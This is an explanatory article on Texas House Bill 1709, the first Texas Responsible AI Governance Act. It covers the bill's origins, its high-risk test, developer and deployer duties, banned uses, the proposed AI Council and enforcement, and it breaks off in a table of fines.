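# Texas House Bill 1709: the first version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act

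## Where the bill came from: Colorado, Capriglione and a group of state lawmakers, 2023 to 2024

Texas House Bill 1709 would have put duties on companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House of Representatives, filed it on 23 December 2024. The bill died on 2 June 2025, the last day of the legislature's regular session, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The legislature had adopted Capriglione's much narrower House Bill 149 a day earlier, according to the Digital Policy Alert timeline, and the governor signed it on 22 June.

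Three texts are called the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, usually shortened to TRAIGA: a discussion draft that Capriglione circulated on 28 October 2024 (the October draft), HB 1709 and HB 149.

### Risk-based regulation and its two models

HB 1709 was an example of risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. A spell-checker comes with no duties, while software that ranks job applicants comes with several, because bias in it can keep someone from getting a job. A legislature may consider a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, bad enough to ban. Because the duties depend more on the use than on the technology, the same language model might come with none when it drafts an email and many when an employer uses it to screen résumés.

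Laws of this kind also divide duties between the developer, which builds or substantially modifies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, a report for the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explained that this division reflects what each company can see. Developers know how they designed and trained the system, but often have no access to it once a customer is using it. Deployers see how it treats real applicants or patients, but may know nothing about the training data unless the developer tells them. Legislators therefore tend to ask developers for testing and documentation, and deployers for public notices and monitoring. A company can be both a developer and a deployer. Capriglione added a third role, the distributor, which is anyone other than the developer who makes a system commercially available, such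 as a reseller.

He had two models to work from. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. For some other systems it requires little more than disclosure, such as telling a chatbot's users that it is a machine. It leaves most other uses alone.

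The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 of May 2024, was narrower and had no list of banned practices. It mainly required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from the use of an AI system. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is what a sensible party would do in the circumstances. According to Rice and colleagues, a company that met the act's specific obligations would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption.

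Governor Jared Polis signed the act but complained of a "complex compliance regime" and urged the legislature to simplify it before it took effect in 2026, according to Dean Ball's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025). Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, opposes laws of this type. Colorado has since repealed the act.

Colorado's law was itself modeled on a failed Connecticut bill, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had proposed that comprehensive AI bill earlier in 2024, and it failed under a veto threat from the state's governor, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025).

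### Capriglione and the October draft

Capriglione came to AI regulation through his work on privacy and government technology. The law firm Covington noted that he wrote the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, the state's general privacy law. He and the Republican senator Tan Parker wrote the bill that created a state AI Advisory Council to look at how Texas agencies use AI, and Industry Insider's *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council* reported that the two were appointed to lead it. He also chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus and, from April 2024, a House select committee on AI.

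The bill began in the caucus. On 22 January 2024 the caucus issued a request for information, with answers due by 15 March, and received 47 responses from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, non-profits and academics. Capriglione presented the results on 14 May in a slide deck, *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024). Respondents agreed that Texas should regulate only high-risk uses, give developers and deployers different obligations, and leave enforcement to a single agency. They opposed licensing and any private right of action, which would let individuals sue under the law. They disagreed about which uses were high-risk, who should bear the burden of compliance, and the merits of the European and Colorado texts.

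At the same meeting, Capriglione showed a framework that already contained much of HB 1709. It had a list of forbidden uses close to the European one, under the heading "Unacceptable Risks (already defined)", and it included risk policies, impact assessments and consumer notices for high-risk systems. He said the list of covered decisions was the one in Texas's privacy law, and he compared the impact assessment to a document that law already required. His slides also included a proposal for annual safety reports on very capable general models, meaning those that outperform the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Neither the October draft nor HB 1709 defined such a class of model.

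He argued that Texas should act because Congress would not. Without a comprehensive state bill, he said, smaller bills and local rules would create a patchwork, and Texas already regretted waiting 30 years for a privacy law. On the day of the presentation, Colorado's governor had not yet decided whether to sign that state's bill, and the slide on it included the words "unless vetoed". The Texas framework therefore took shape alongside Colorado's, before it was clear that Colorado's bill would become law.

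Capriglione had hoped to circulate a first draft that summer and file a bill in November. Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* reported that the 41-page draft was not emailed until 28 October, with comments due by 18 November. Covington named the Colorado act and the EU AI Act as the draft's models. LexisNexis' *Major AI Bill Coming to TX Next Year* (2024) raised the possibility that it would become a blueprint for Republican states, as the Colorado and Connecticut texts had become for Democratic ones.

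The draft departed on one point from what the respondents had agreed on, by giving individuals a limited right to sue over banned uses. Capriglione removed this right at the request of business groups. The Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), which had sent detailed comments and was unhappy that so few were adopted, judged that HB 1709 otherwise closely followed the draft. Capriglione presented the bill as the result of long collaboration with industry, academics, advocacy groups and the public, and told Reform Austin that he wanted it to be a blueprint "that other states and nations can follow".

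### The working group

During the same months Capriglione belonged to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (the working group), a national group of legislators. Maroney had announced plans for it in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September. By October 2024 it had over 200 members from more than 45 states. Maroney chaired its bipartisan steering committee. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which convened the group, listed Capriglione, the Colorado senator Robert Rodriguez and the Virginia delegate Michelle Maldonado among the committee's other members.

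Maroney told Pluribus News that the idea grew out of earlier state work on privacy laws, when technology companies complained loudly about having to follow a different law in each state. Legislators who talked to one another early could agree on common concepts and definitions and still write bills to suit their own states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page, the steering committee chose the topics, and open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and their staff. Participants could not disclose who had said what.

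On 12 December 2024, eleven days before Capriglione filed HB 1709, lawmakers from 32 states published an open letter through the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Maroney, Rodriguez and Capriglione signed it. The lawmakers wrote that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and planned to release draft model legislation by the beginning of January. They added that if some members drafted a model, that did not mean the others endorsed it.

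The group discussed the Texas bill at a hearing on 27 January 2025. Bethany Abbate testified for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025). She commented on "the model legislation", then on Connecticut's variation of it, and then separately on the Texas bill, which she thought was largely in line with Colorado's law and the European approach. She complained, among other things, that Texas had introduced a new category, the distributor, and left its responsibilities unclear. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy organisation, addressed the group that same week because the group had asked it to discuss the Connecticut and Texas bills.

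### Who influenced the Texas text?

By then the Forum's role was in dispute. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute challenged the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media on 24 January 2025, and Polonetsky answered that the Forum was a "neutral facilitator", according to a news report excerpted in R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*.

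Ball made a fuller case three weeks later. He listed a dozen states with bills like Colorado's, including Texas, and observed that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one. The bills shared mechanisms and often identical language. Forum staff had written broadly supportive articles about them, and legislators had publicly thanked the staff. Ball conceded that nobody could say who had "led" the effort, but he found it hard to believe that the Forum had been entirely neutral. He thought its role was, in many ways, to bring European technology regulation to American state legislatures.

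Polonetsky replied on 25 February that the Future of Privacy Forum did not work to import European-style rules and had played no role in the Texas bill. He wrote that Capriglione had crafted the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a well-known conservative group. In the same statement, he announced that the Forum would stop supporting the working group to protect its reputation for neutrality.

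Ball's argument relies heavily on shared wording, and one clause is a good test of how much such overlap can prove. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts four kinds of system from the high-risk label, including those that only look for patterns in decisions people have already made. Software that flags a teacher whose grading has drifted from its usual level is an example. HB 1709 and the Virginia bill that Ball quoted beside the European text also exempt such systems.

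| | EU AI Act | HB 1709 | Virginia's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system detects | "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" | The same words | "any decision-making patterns or any deviations from pre-existing decision-making patterns" |
| Condition | No replacing or influencing a completed human assessment without "proper human review" | The same, but with "sufficient human review" | None |
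| The other three EU exemptions | Present | Absent | Present |

The Texas clause is too close to the European one to be a coincidence, and the changed adjective is a clue to how it reached Texas. According to the news report that R Street excerpted, all the state bills had an exception for "sufficient human review", though Virginia's clause, as Ball quoted it, has no such condition. If several states did use the phrase, Texas probably took the clause from another American bill that had already adapted the European text, and Colorado's act is the obvious candidate.

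That finding concerns sources and does not identify a drafter. Anyone could have copied the clause from a published bill. It was already in the October draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, two months before the working group's models were due. The draft also shows that European wording could reach Texas in other ways. Its definition of an AI system repeated, nearly word for word, one already in Texas law. The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) traced that earlier definition to a European Union expert group of 2019.

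The test for when an AI system counts as high-risk has a similarly mixed history. Capriglione used the phrase "controlling factor" in May 2024 and "contributing factor" in October. HB 1709, which he filed in December, used "substantial factor", a term Rice and colleagues had traced from Connecticut's bill into Colorado's. He adapted the term for Texas by defining it more strictly than Colorado had.

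The Forum's denial deserves some scepticism, though nothing here shows that it helped write Capriglione's draft. Maroney told Privacy Daily that the Forum had been "purely providing administrative support", but its staff had written in September 2024 that it "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Maroney also sat on the leadership council of the Forum's AI centre, according to a biographical note in Lawfare.

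Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, went further than Ball. In a letter of 7 April 2025 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he named the Texas bill among measures "developed with FPF's assistance". The committee's accompanying press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called the Forum "a key player in the creation" of the bill. Neither document cites a draft, an email or a witness for the claim. Ball's claim that the lawmakers coordinated is well supported, since they had announced it themselves in their open letter. The claim that the Forum wrote or steered the Texas text remains unproven, and it would also be hard to disprove because the closed sessions were confidential.

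The working group did not dissolve immediately after losing its convener. In April 2025 Maroney described it as "on pause" and said it would continue with a new organisation's help. In May its members were preparing an open letter against a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). The closest replacement was the State AI Policy Forum for legislators and their staff, which Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy first convened on 26 September 2025. Kshirsagar (2025) announced in *The State AI Policy Forum* that it would have a neutral host, a steering committee of legislators and confidential sessions, much as the working group had. But the announcement did not mention the earlier group, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle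 AI policy challenges* treated the forum as a new body offering legislators a fresh start. No organisation appears to have publicly taken over the working group.

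## Which AI systems counted as high-risk, and what companies had to do

Nearly every duty in HB 1709 depended on whether an AI system was high-risk, meaning that it was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A company with no high-risk systems still had to obey the bill's bans, but it had very little to write or disclose.

The bill defined AI systems broadly, as machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models for tasks normally associated with human intelligence. Dean Ball, who reviewed the filed text in Hyperdimensional in January 2025, noted that this would cover everything from linear regressions to language models. The bill therefore relied mostly on the high-risk label to narrow its scope.

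### The thirteen kinds of decision

A consequential decision was one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to something on a list of 13, or on its cost, terms or conditions. Eight of the 13 were also in Colorado's act: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Capriglione had five more:

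- criminal justice, from case assessments and plea agreements to parole
- residential utilities
- transportation
- elections and voting
- "constitutionally protected services or products"

The bill did not define the last phrase, and its scope is unclear. It might have covered firearms and newspapers, for example. The October draft had also listed food and surveillance systems, which Capriglione dropped.

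The bill named 19 technologies that did not count as high-risk, including spreadsheets, spell-checkers, fraud detection and customer-service chatbots. The list changed almost nothing, because the exemptions did not apply to a technology that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and any other technology would not have been high-risk anyway.

The small-business exemption mattered much more. The bill's AI rules did not apply to any company that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, under size limits that vary by industry. The rules covered any larger company that did business or advertised in Texas, or whose products Texans used.

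### What made a factor "substantial"

A factor was substantial only if it met all three of these conditions:

- someone considers it when making the consequential decision
- it is likely to alter the outcome
- it is "weighed more heavily than any other factor contributing to the consequential decision"

The third condition was new and the hardest to meet. In October, Capriglione had used the term "contributing factor", meaning a factor intended to be considered alone or with other criteria, or to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Almost any use of an AI output in a decision would have met that test, however little weight the output carried.

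Colorado's AI act also uses the term "substantial factor", but defines it much more loosely than HB 1709 and doesn't require the AI output to outweigh other factors. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines a substantial factor as one that assists in making a consequential decision, is capable of altering the outcome, and comes from an AI system. All three conditions must be met, but Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024) mistakenly joined them with "or". The error matters less than it might, because a further clause includes any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone uses as a basis for the decision.

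Fisher Phillips' *Texas Considers Sweeping AI Legislation* (2025), a note for employers, called the Texas definitions broader than Colorado's. This was true of the list of decisions but not of the threshold.

In a hypothetical case, a large Texas lender buys a credit-risk score from an AI vendor. The score counts for 60% of each loan decision, income for 25% and repayment history for 15%. The system is high-risk because the lender considers the score, the score is likely to alter the outcome, and, as the third condition requires, no other factor outweighs it. The vendor must give the lender a High-Risk Report. Both companies need a written risk management policy, and the lender must complete an impact assessment every year.

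Now suppose the score counts for 30% and the applicant's debt-to-income ratio for 40%. The score may still decide many applications, but the debt ratio outweighs it, so the system is not high-risk for this lender, and neither company has to write those documents for it. The October draft and Colorado's act would have covered both cases.

The test was less clear-cut than percentages suggest. It depended on rank, so a score worth 30% would have been a substantial factor beside seven others worth 10% each. The bill did not explain how to count factors, so a lender could have merged income and debts into one "ability to repay" factor so that the score no longer ranked first, without changing any loan decisions. Human loan officers mostly do not assign percentages. The vendor may not know how each customer weighs the score, so a cautious vendor would probably have written the report for all of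 them.

### Reasonable care and the developer's report

Developers, distributors and deployers all had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers were responsible only for risks arising from the intended and contracted uses. HB 1709 relied on existing law to define algorithmic discrimination, which it described as unlawful discrimination against a protected classification. The October draft had referred to unlawful "differential treatment or impact". Ball welcomed the change but thought courts would still allow claims of disparate impact, which are based on a practice's effects and don't require proof of intent.

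A company that knew, or had reason to know, that a system did not meet the bill's requirements had to act immediately. Developers had to correct it, if necessary by withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. Distributors had to take it off the market and deployers had to stop using it until it complied. Each had to inform the others. Developers also had to investigate known risks of discrimination, misuse of personal data or deceptive manipulation and report to the attorney general in writing.

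A distributor or deployer took on the developer's duties if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or changed the purpose of an ordinary system so that it became high-risk. For example, an employer that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a résumé screener could have taken on those duties.

The developer had to give the deployer the High-Risk Report before supplying the system. The report had to cover how the deployer should and should not use the system, its limitations and discrimination risks, the type of training data, and the developer's checks on that data for unlawful bias. It also included measurements of accuracy, explainability, transparency, reliability and security, and advice for the deployer's risk policy. After a substantial modification, the developer had 30 days to provide updated information.

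Developers also had to keep detailed records of the data used to train generative AI. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* that this appeared to go beyond the EU AI Act, which requires only summaries.

### The deployer's impact assessment

The impact assessment was the deployer's main document. As far as the deployer could reasonably know them, it had to set out:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits
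- any known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against them
- the kinds of data that go in and the outputs that come out
- the kinds of data the deployer used to customize the system, if any
- the metrics for its performance, and its known limitations
- transparency measures, including any notice to consumers
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment
- cybersecurity measures and threat modeling, meaning an analysis of how someone might attack the system

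The first seven items match Colorado's list almost word for word, and Texas added the eighth. The deployer, or a contractor, had to complete an assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The deployer had to keep the records for three years after it last deployed the system. The October draft had required an assessment twice a year. Capriglione had changed that requirement, but Fisher Phillips was still telling employers in February 2025 that assessments were due twice a year.

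Companies could also use one assessment for a comparable set of systems, and they could reuse an assessment made under another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. A bank that already reviewed its lending models for discrimination, for example, might have had little to add.

HB 1709 counted a modification as substantial only if it was deliberate and "reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination". Most routine updates would not increase that risk, though a company would still have had to check each one. Ball therefore seems to have overstated the burden when he warned that companies would be "writing and updating these compliance documents constantly" because developers modify leading language models almost monthly.

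The bill also had a large gap: a developer that deployed its own system did not have to produce an impact assessment unless it also supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer. If the lender in the example had built its score in-house, it would not have needed an assessment, although the risk to borrowers would have been the same. Colorado has a similar clause, but it excuses such companies only from the developer's documentation, which is pointless when a developer is its own customer. The Texas bill instead excused them from the impact assessment, which protects the public. This may have been a drafting mistake, but Capriglione kept it from the October draft.

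### Policies, notices and the right to appeal

Developers and deployers both needed a risk management policy before deployment, explaining how they would identify, document and reduce the risk of discrimination and of banned uses. How elaborate the policy had to be depended on the company's size, the system's uses, the sensitivity of the data and any guidance from the state's banking or insurance regulator. Companies also had to consider voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The October draft had cited NIST's general framework for AI risk, while HB 1709 cited the framework's supplement on generative AI, which is a poor fit for loan-scoring models because they usually produce only a number.

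Consumers were to receive a notice before or during any interaction with a high-risk system. It had to tell them:

- that they were dealing with AI, even if this was obvious
- what the system was for, and how to contact the deployer
- which decision it might make or influence, and on what factors
- how its human and automated parts worked together
- what rights they had

Companies could make the disclosure through a link to a web page. The duty applied only to systems "intended to interact with consumers", and a score calculated in a lender's back office does not obviously interact with anyone. A borrower might therefore never have learned of the score, even if it made up 60% of the lending decision.

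A deployer that discovered algorithmic discrimination had to notify the affected consumers as soon as practicable. It also had to notify the proposed AI Council, the attorney general or its industry's regulator. The October draft had set a ten-day limit and had also covered discrimination that was merely likely. Online platforms separately had to make advertisers agree not to use high-risk systems on their services in ways that could expose users to discrimination.

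A consumer could appeal a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and could obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bill did not specify who would hear the appeal, how soon, or whether a human had to be involved. The right to appeal covered only decisions "made by" a high-risk system. The October draft had allowed appeals whether or not a human oversaw the decision. The bill omitted that wording, so a lender could have argued that its loan officer had made the decision and the system's score had only informed it.

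Capriglione also removed the October draft's requirement that deployers of high-risk systems assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee consequential decisions.

As in Colorado, a company that complied with these duties was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise, so the paperwork also served as a legal defence. Read literally, the clause was circular, because reasonable care was itself one of the duties. It was presumably meant to cover only the duties to produce documents, notices and reports.

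### The main differences from Colorado's duties

| | HB 1709 | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers, distributors and deployers | Developers and deployers |
| Small companies | Exempt from all the AI rules | Deployers with fewer than 50 employees exempt from some duties, on conditions |
| Risk management policy | Developers and deployers | Deployers only |
| Separate yearly check for discrimination | No (the October draft had one) | Yes |
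| Notice before a decision | Only if the system interacts with consumers | For any high-risk system |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation on request, and an appeal of no specified kind | Reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where feasible |
| Report of discrimination | To consumers and a state body, as soon as practicable | To the attorney general, within 90 days |
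| Public statement about high-risk systems | None | On the company's website |

HB 1709 would have covered more kinds of companies and decisions than Colorado's AI act. Colorado's act would have given more protection to people whom a system had turned down, who would have received the reasons without asking and could have corrected the data behind them. Neither set of duties was tested in practice, because HB 1709 died and, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) noted, Colorado never implemented its act.

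### Ball's seven hiring tools

Ball thought that even the narrower HB 1709 covered far too much. He argued that the bill was written as if decisions were rare, when people and software make countless decisions every day. He gave the example of a company that uses seven AI tools to help hire one employee. Each tool, he wrote, would be a substantial factor in a consequential decision and would need an impact assessment, probably a separate one. However, it is doubtful whether most of these tools would meet the three conditions.

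| Use of AI | Does it meet all three? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the job description | No | Nobody weighs the advert's wording when choosing among applicants |
| Targeting adverts on social media | Arguable | The algorithm may decide who hears of the job, but the platform runs it |
| Screening out bots and malicious applicants | Arguable | It can end an application, but should rarely affect a genuine one |
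| Filtering applications | Yes | It is often the main reason an applicant gets no further |
| Scheduling interviews and contacting candidates | No | The employer has already chosen whom to contact |
| Extracting information from résumés | Usually no | Someone else weighs the information, unless the tool also scores it |
| Setting a salary | Yes, if the employer mostly follows the figure | Pay is one of the terms of employment |

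Two of the seven pass fairly clearly, and two more might. Ball's underlying complaint is harder to dismiss, because the bill did not define what counts as a single decision. An algorithm that targets job adverts has only a minor influence on whom a company hires, but if choosing who sees the advert is a separate decision, the algorithm is the main factor in it and probably the only one. The bill referred to "any decision" affecting "an employment opportunity", which gives Ball's reading some support.

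All seven examples have a more basic problem, which Ball did not mention. A consequential decision had to affect a consumer, and HB 1709 defined a consumer as a Texas resident "acting only in an individual or household context", expressly excluding anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". A job applicant is arguably acting in an employment context. On a literal reading, the bill listed employment among the covered decisions, but no applicant or employee could be a consumer affected by one.

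A court might well have rejected a reading that left one of the bill's categories empty. It could have held, for instance, that people are not in an employment context until they are hired, but that would still have excluded promotions and dismissals. The October draft avoided this problem by counting every Texas resident as a consumer, as Colorado's 2024 act did for its own residents. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced that act, removed any doubt by expressly including employees and job applicants.

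### Scherer's rubber stamp

Matt Scherer, a senior policy counsel at the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, thought companies could escape the bill too easily. He told Meyer that the new definition would let them ignore the law by "assigning a human to rubber-stamp algorithmic 'recommendations'". He said this had already happened with New York City's law on AI in hiring, and that the bill's other rules on AI-driven decisions hardly mattered while the loophole remained. According to Meyer, Scherer also described the October draft's "contributing factor" as Colorado's test. Colorado's statute doesn't use that term, but its definition is loose enough for the comparison to hold.

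The bill's text does not quite support Scherer. Its test was how much weight the AI output carried in a decision, and it made no exception for decisions that a human formally makes. If a manager approves every recommendation without looking at anything else, the recommendation is still the factor that weighs most. A broader reading of "decision" also narrows Scherer's loophole. If ranking the applicants counts as a decision of its own, as Ball's reading implies, a manager's signature at the end of the process would not take the ranking tool outside the law.

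In practice Scherer had a good point, because the company would have judged whether its own system was high-risk. A manager can always claim to have given more weight to the interview than to the score, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. The October draft offered some protection against this, since its threshold did not depend on relative weight and its oversight duty required reviewers with competence and authority. HB 1709 had neither provision, and it did not require a company that considered itself below the threshold to record how it had weighed the factors, so the attorney general might have had few records to check the claim against.

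## Banned uses, the proposed AI Council and enforcement

HB 1709 banned six uses of AI outright, whether or not the system was high-risk.

### The six bans

- Harmful manipulation: using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them into one likely to cause significant harm
- Social scoring: rating people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics in order to give them a social score or a similar "valuation"
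- Identification from scraped images: identifying a specific person with a system built from biometric identifiers, such as face geometry or voiceprints, and images gathered from public sources
- Inferring sensitive attributes: using biometric identifiers to work out someone's race, ethnicity, sex, political opinions, beliefs or mental health diagnosis
- Exploiting personal attributes: using someone's race, age, disability, economic situation or similar traits to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause harm
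- Unlawful sexual images: building or deploying a system that produces, helps to produce or "is capable of producing" child pornography or sexual deepfakes

The bans on manipulation and exploitation applied to a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company could have broken them without meaning to. Capriglione also lowered the threshold in the ban on exploitation from "significant harm" in the October draft to "harm" in HB 1709. An algorithm that learned to show payday-loan adverts to people in debt might have met that lower threshold.

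The ban on social scoring was also broad. It applied to companies as well as governments, did not require that the score hurt anyone, and left "social score" undefined. A retailer that ranked customers by their predicted spending would arguably have made a "valuation" of them. In *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts objected that a company could still do the same scoring without AI. He was right, because the bill defined AI as machine learning, so the ban would not have covered a fixed points formula.

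The October draft had a seventh ban, on systems that infer, "or are capable of" inferring, a person's emotions without express consent. Capriglione dropped it from HB 1709, though Roberts and TCJL still listed it in their summaries of the bill. Consumer Reports' *Statement on the unveiling of a draft Texas artificial intelligence bill* had welcomed the draft's bans in general.

### "Capable of" and general-purpose image models

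Four of the October draft's bans depended on what a system could do, whatever its purpose. Ball explained in his Hyperdimensional essay on the draft, *California, Hold My Beer*, that OpenAI's GPT-4o could tell from a recording that a speaker was a man, so it was "capable of" inferring sex from a biometric identifier. Every language model can also recognise emotions in text. He concluded that the draft seemed to ban at least one leading model by accident.

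Capriglione limited the ban on inferring sensitive attributes to systems built for that "specific purpose", and the ban on scraped images to systems deployed to identify someone. Most of the wording behind critics' warning that HB 1709 could outlaw GPT-4o was gone by January 2025, when Meyer still reported the warning.

The ban on sexual images kept the phrase "capable of", which could have extended it to general-purpose image and video models. Under the Texas deepfake offence, reproduced in WomensLaw's *Unlawful Production or Distribution of Certain Sexually Explicit Videos*, a video is unlawful if someone knowingly makes it to deceive and without the consent of the person it appears to show. Consent and intent depend on how someone uses a model, so a model that can make a lawful nude video can also make an unlawful one. Developers can filter the training data and block certain requests,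 but users often get around these safeguards, and the bill made no allowance for developers who used them. On a literal reading, a developer could have broken the law even if nobody had misused its model.

The deepfake part of the ban referred to an unlawful "video or image", but the offence it cited then covered only videos. The Texas Legislature created that offence in 2023 through *S.B. No. 1361* and widened it to "media" in 2025 through *H.B. No. 449*. Until that change, the ban would have applied to still-image models mainly through its other part, on child pornography.

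One reason to focus on capability was that the maker of a tool that "undresses" people in photographs can easily claim that it is a general photo editor. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025) described a rise in cheap tools of this kind. However, the small-business exemption would have let a small company sell one without breaking the ban, while large companies with heavily safeguarded models could have been in violation. Scherer, who largely supported the bill, told Meyer that the provision raised free-speech concerns. A developer could have relied on another clause, which barred reading the bill as restricting free speech, but a court would then have had to decide how much of the ban remained. In HB 149, Capriglione replaced "capable of" with "sole intent".

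### The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council

The bill proposed a Texas Artificial Intelligence Council attached to the governor's office. The governor would have appointed four members of the public and chosen the chair. The lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House would each have appointed two more. These eight would have had votes and served four-year terms. A senator and a House member would have sat as non-voting members.

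The bill also barred state and federal officeholders from joining the Council, which, read literally, excluded the two legislators who were supposed to sit on it. The rule caused no conflict in the October draft, whose eight-member Council had no legislators, and Capriglione seems to have added their seats without changing it. A court would probably have treated the legislators as an exception.

The October draft gave the Council the broad goal of ensuring that AI development was "safe, ethical, and in the public interest". R Street Institute's *Texas Should Reject the European Path Toward AI Regulation* complained that the draft defined none of these terms and left officials to interpret them. HB 1709 gave the Council a longer and more specific list of tasks:

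- finding gaps in the state's criminal and product-liability laws, and recommending changes to the legislature
- finding laws that impede AI innovation
- looking for ways to use AI in state government
- investigating regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies
- investigating whether technology companies use tools to censor competitors or users
- advising state agencies on the ethical and legal use of AI, and training their staff

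Ball found several of these tasks comical. He suggested that HB 1709 would itself impede innovation. He also predicted that companies would censor their models heavily to avoid liability for discrimination, so the Council could end up investigating them for complying with the bill.

### Would it have been America's most powerful AI regulator?

In Hyperdimensional, Ball called the Council "the most powerful AI regulator in America" because a clause let it adopt rules, including "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment". He had written in his earlier essay that such rules would have the force of law, so a single agency could regulate nearly every aspect of AI for companies with ties to Texas. He thought the regulator in SB 1047, the California AI bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have had only narrow rulemaking powers by comparison.

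The bill's text gives Ball's claim limited support. The Council could adopt only rules "necessary to administer its duties under this chapter", and those duties were largely advisory. It could issue opinions only on the state's own use of AI, and issuing them did not require binding rules for private companies.

Enforcement is a bigger problem for Ball's claim. He listed the Council among the bodies that could enforce the law, but the bill gave it no power to sue, fine or even demand documents for its own investigations. The attorney general could enforce only the chapter with the bans and the companies' duties. The Council's powers were in a different chapter, so a company would not have faced a fine just for ignoring a Council standard.

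The clause expressly listed standards for "development and deployment" among the rules the Council could make, so a lawyer could have argued that the legislature had decided such standards were necessary. The words would otherwise have had little effect, because state agencies buy much more AI than they develop. The standards might also have mattered indirectly, if a court had consulted them when deciding whether a company had used reasonable care.

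An ambitious Council could have tested both points. But because it could not enforce its rules, it would have been a much weaker regulator than Ball described, and the attorney general would have had more power over AI companies. HB 149 settled the question by barring the Council from making binding rules.

### The attorney general's powers

The bill let the attorney general investigate on "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating it, and required the attorney general to set up an online form for consumer complaints. TCJL expected consumers unhappy with a company's answer to their appeal to use the form.

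The attorney general's main tool was the civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over information before any lawsuit. The bill borrowed the procedure from Texas antitrust law, as set out in Justia's *Civil Investigative Demands* (2023). Under the October draft, the attorney general could ask for a company's risk management policy. HB 1709 also let the attorney general ask for the company's impact assessments. This gave companies a reason to write the assessments cautiously, since a frank account of a system's discrimination risks could become evidence against them.

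Before suing, the attorney general had to give the company 30 days' notice and identify the provisions it had allegedly violated. A developer or deployer could avoid the lawsuit by fixing the problem within that time and sending a written statement with supporting documents. It also had to notify the Council and, where feasible, the affected consumer, and change its internal policies if necessary.

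State agencies could separately punish people they licensed, such as doctors or insurance agents, for breaking one of the six bans. An agency could suspend or revoke the licence and impose a penalty of up to $100,000. Capriglione added this power in December, and the 30-day cure period did not apply to it.

The Insurance Council of Texas, a trade group, had complained that the October draft would make insurers answer to several agencies unfamiliar with their business. It wanted the Department of Insurance, which already policed unfair discrimination by insurers, to remain in charge.

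Ball feared a regulator with too much power to make rules, but TCJL worried that businesses would struggle to comply without one. Commenting on HB 149 in its *AI*, TCJL said it would have preferred an agency that wrote clear rules in collaboration with businesses, because enforcement by the attorney general alone would mean "no rules, just one-off lawsuits".

### The fines

Capriglione raised every fine between the October draft and HB 1709, and raised those for ordinary violations tenfold.

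| | October draft | HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation not cured in time, or breach of a written statement | $5,000 to $10,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
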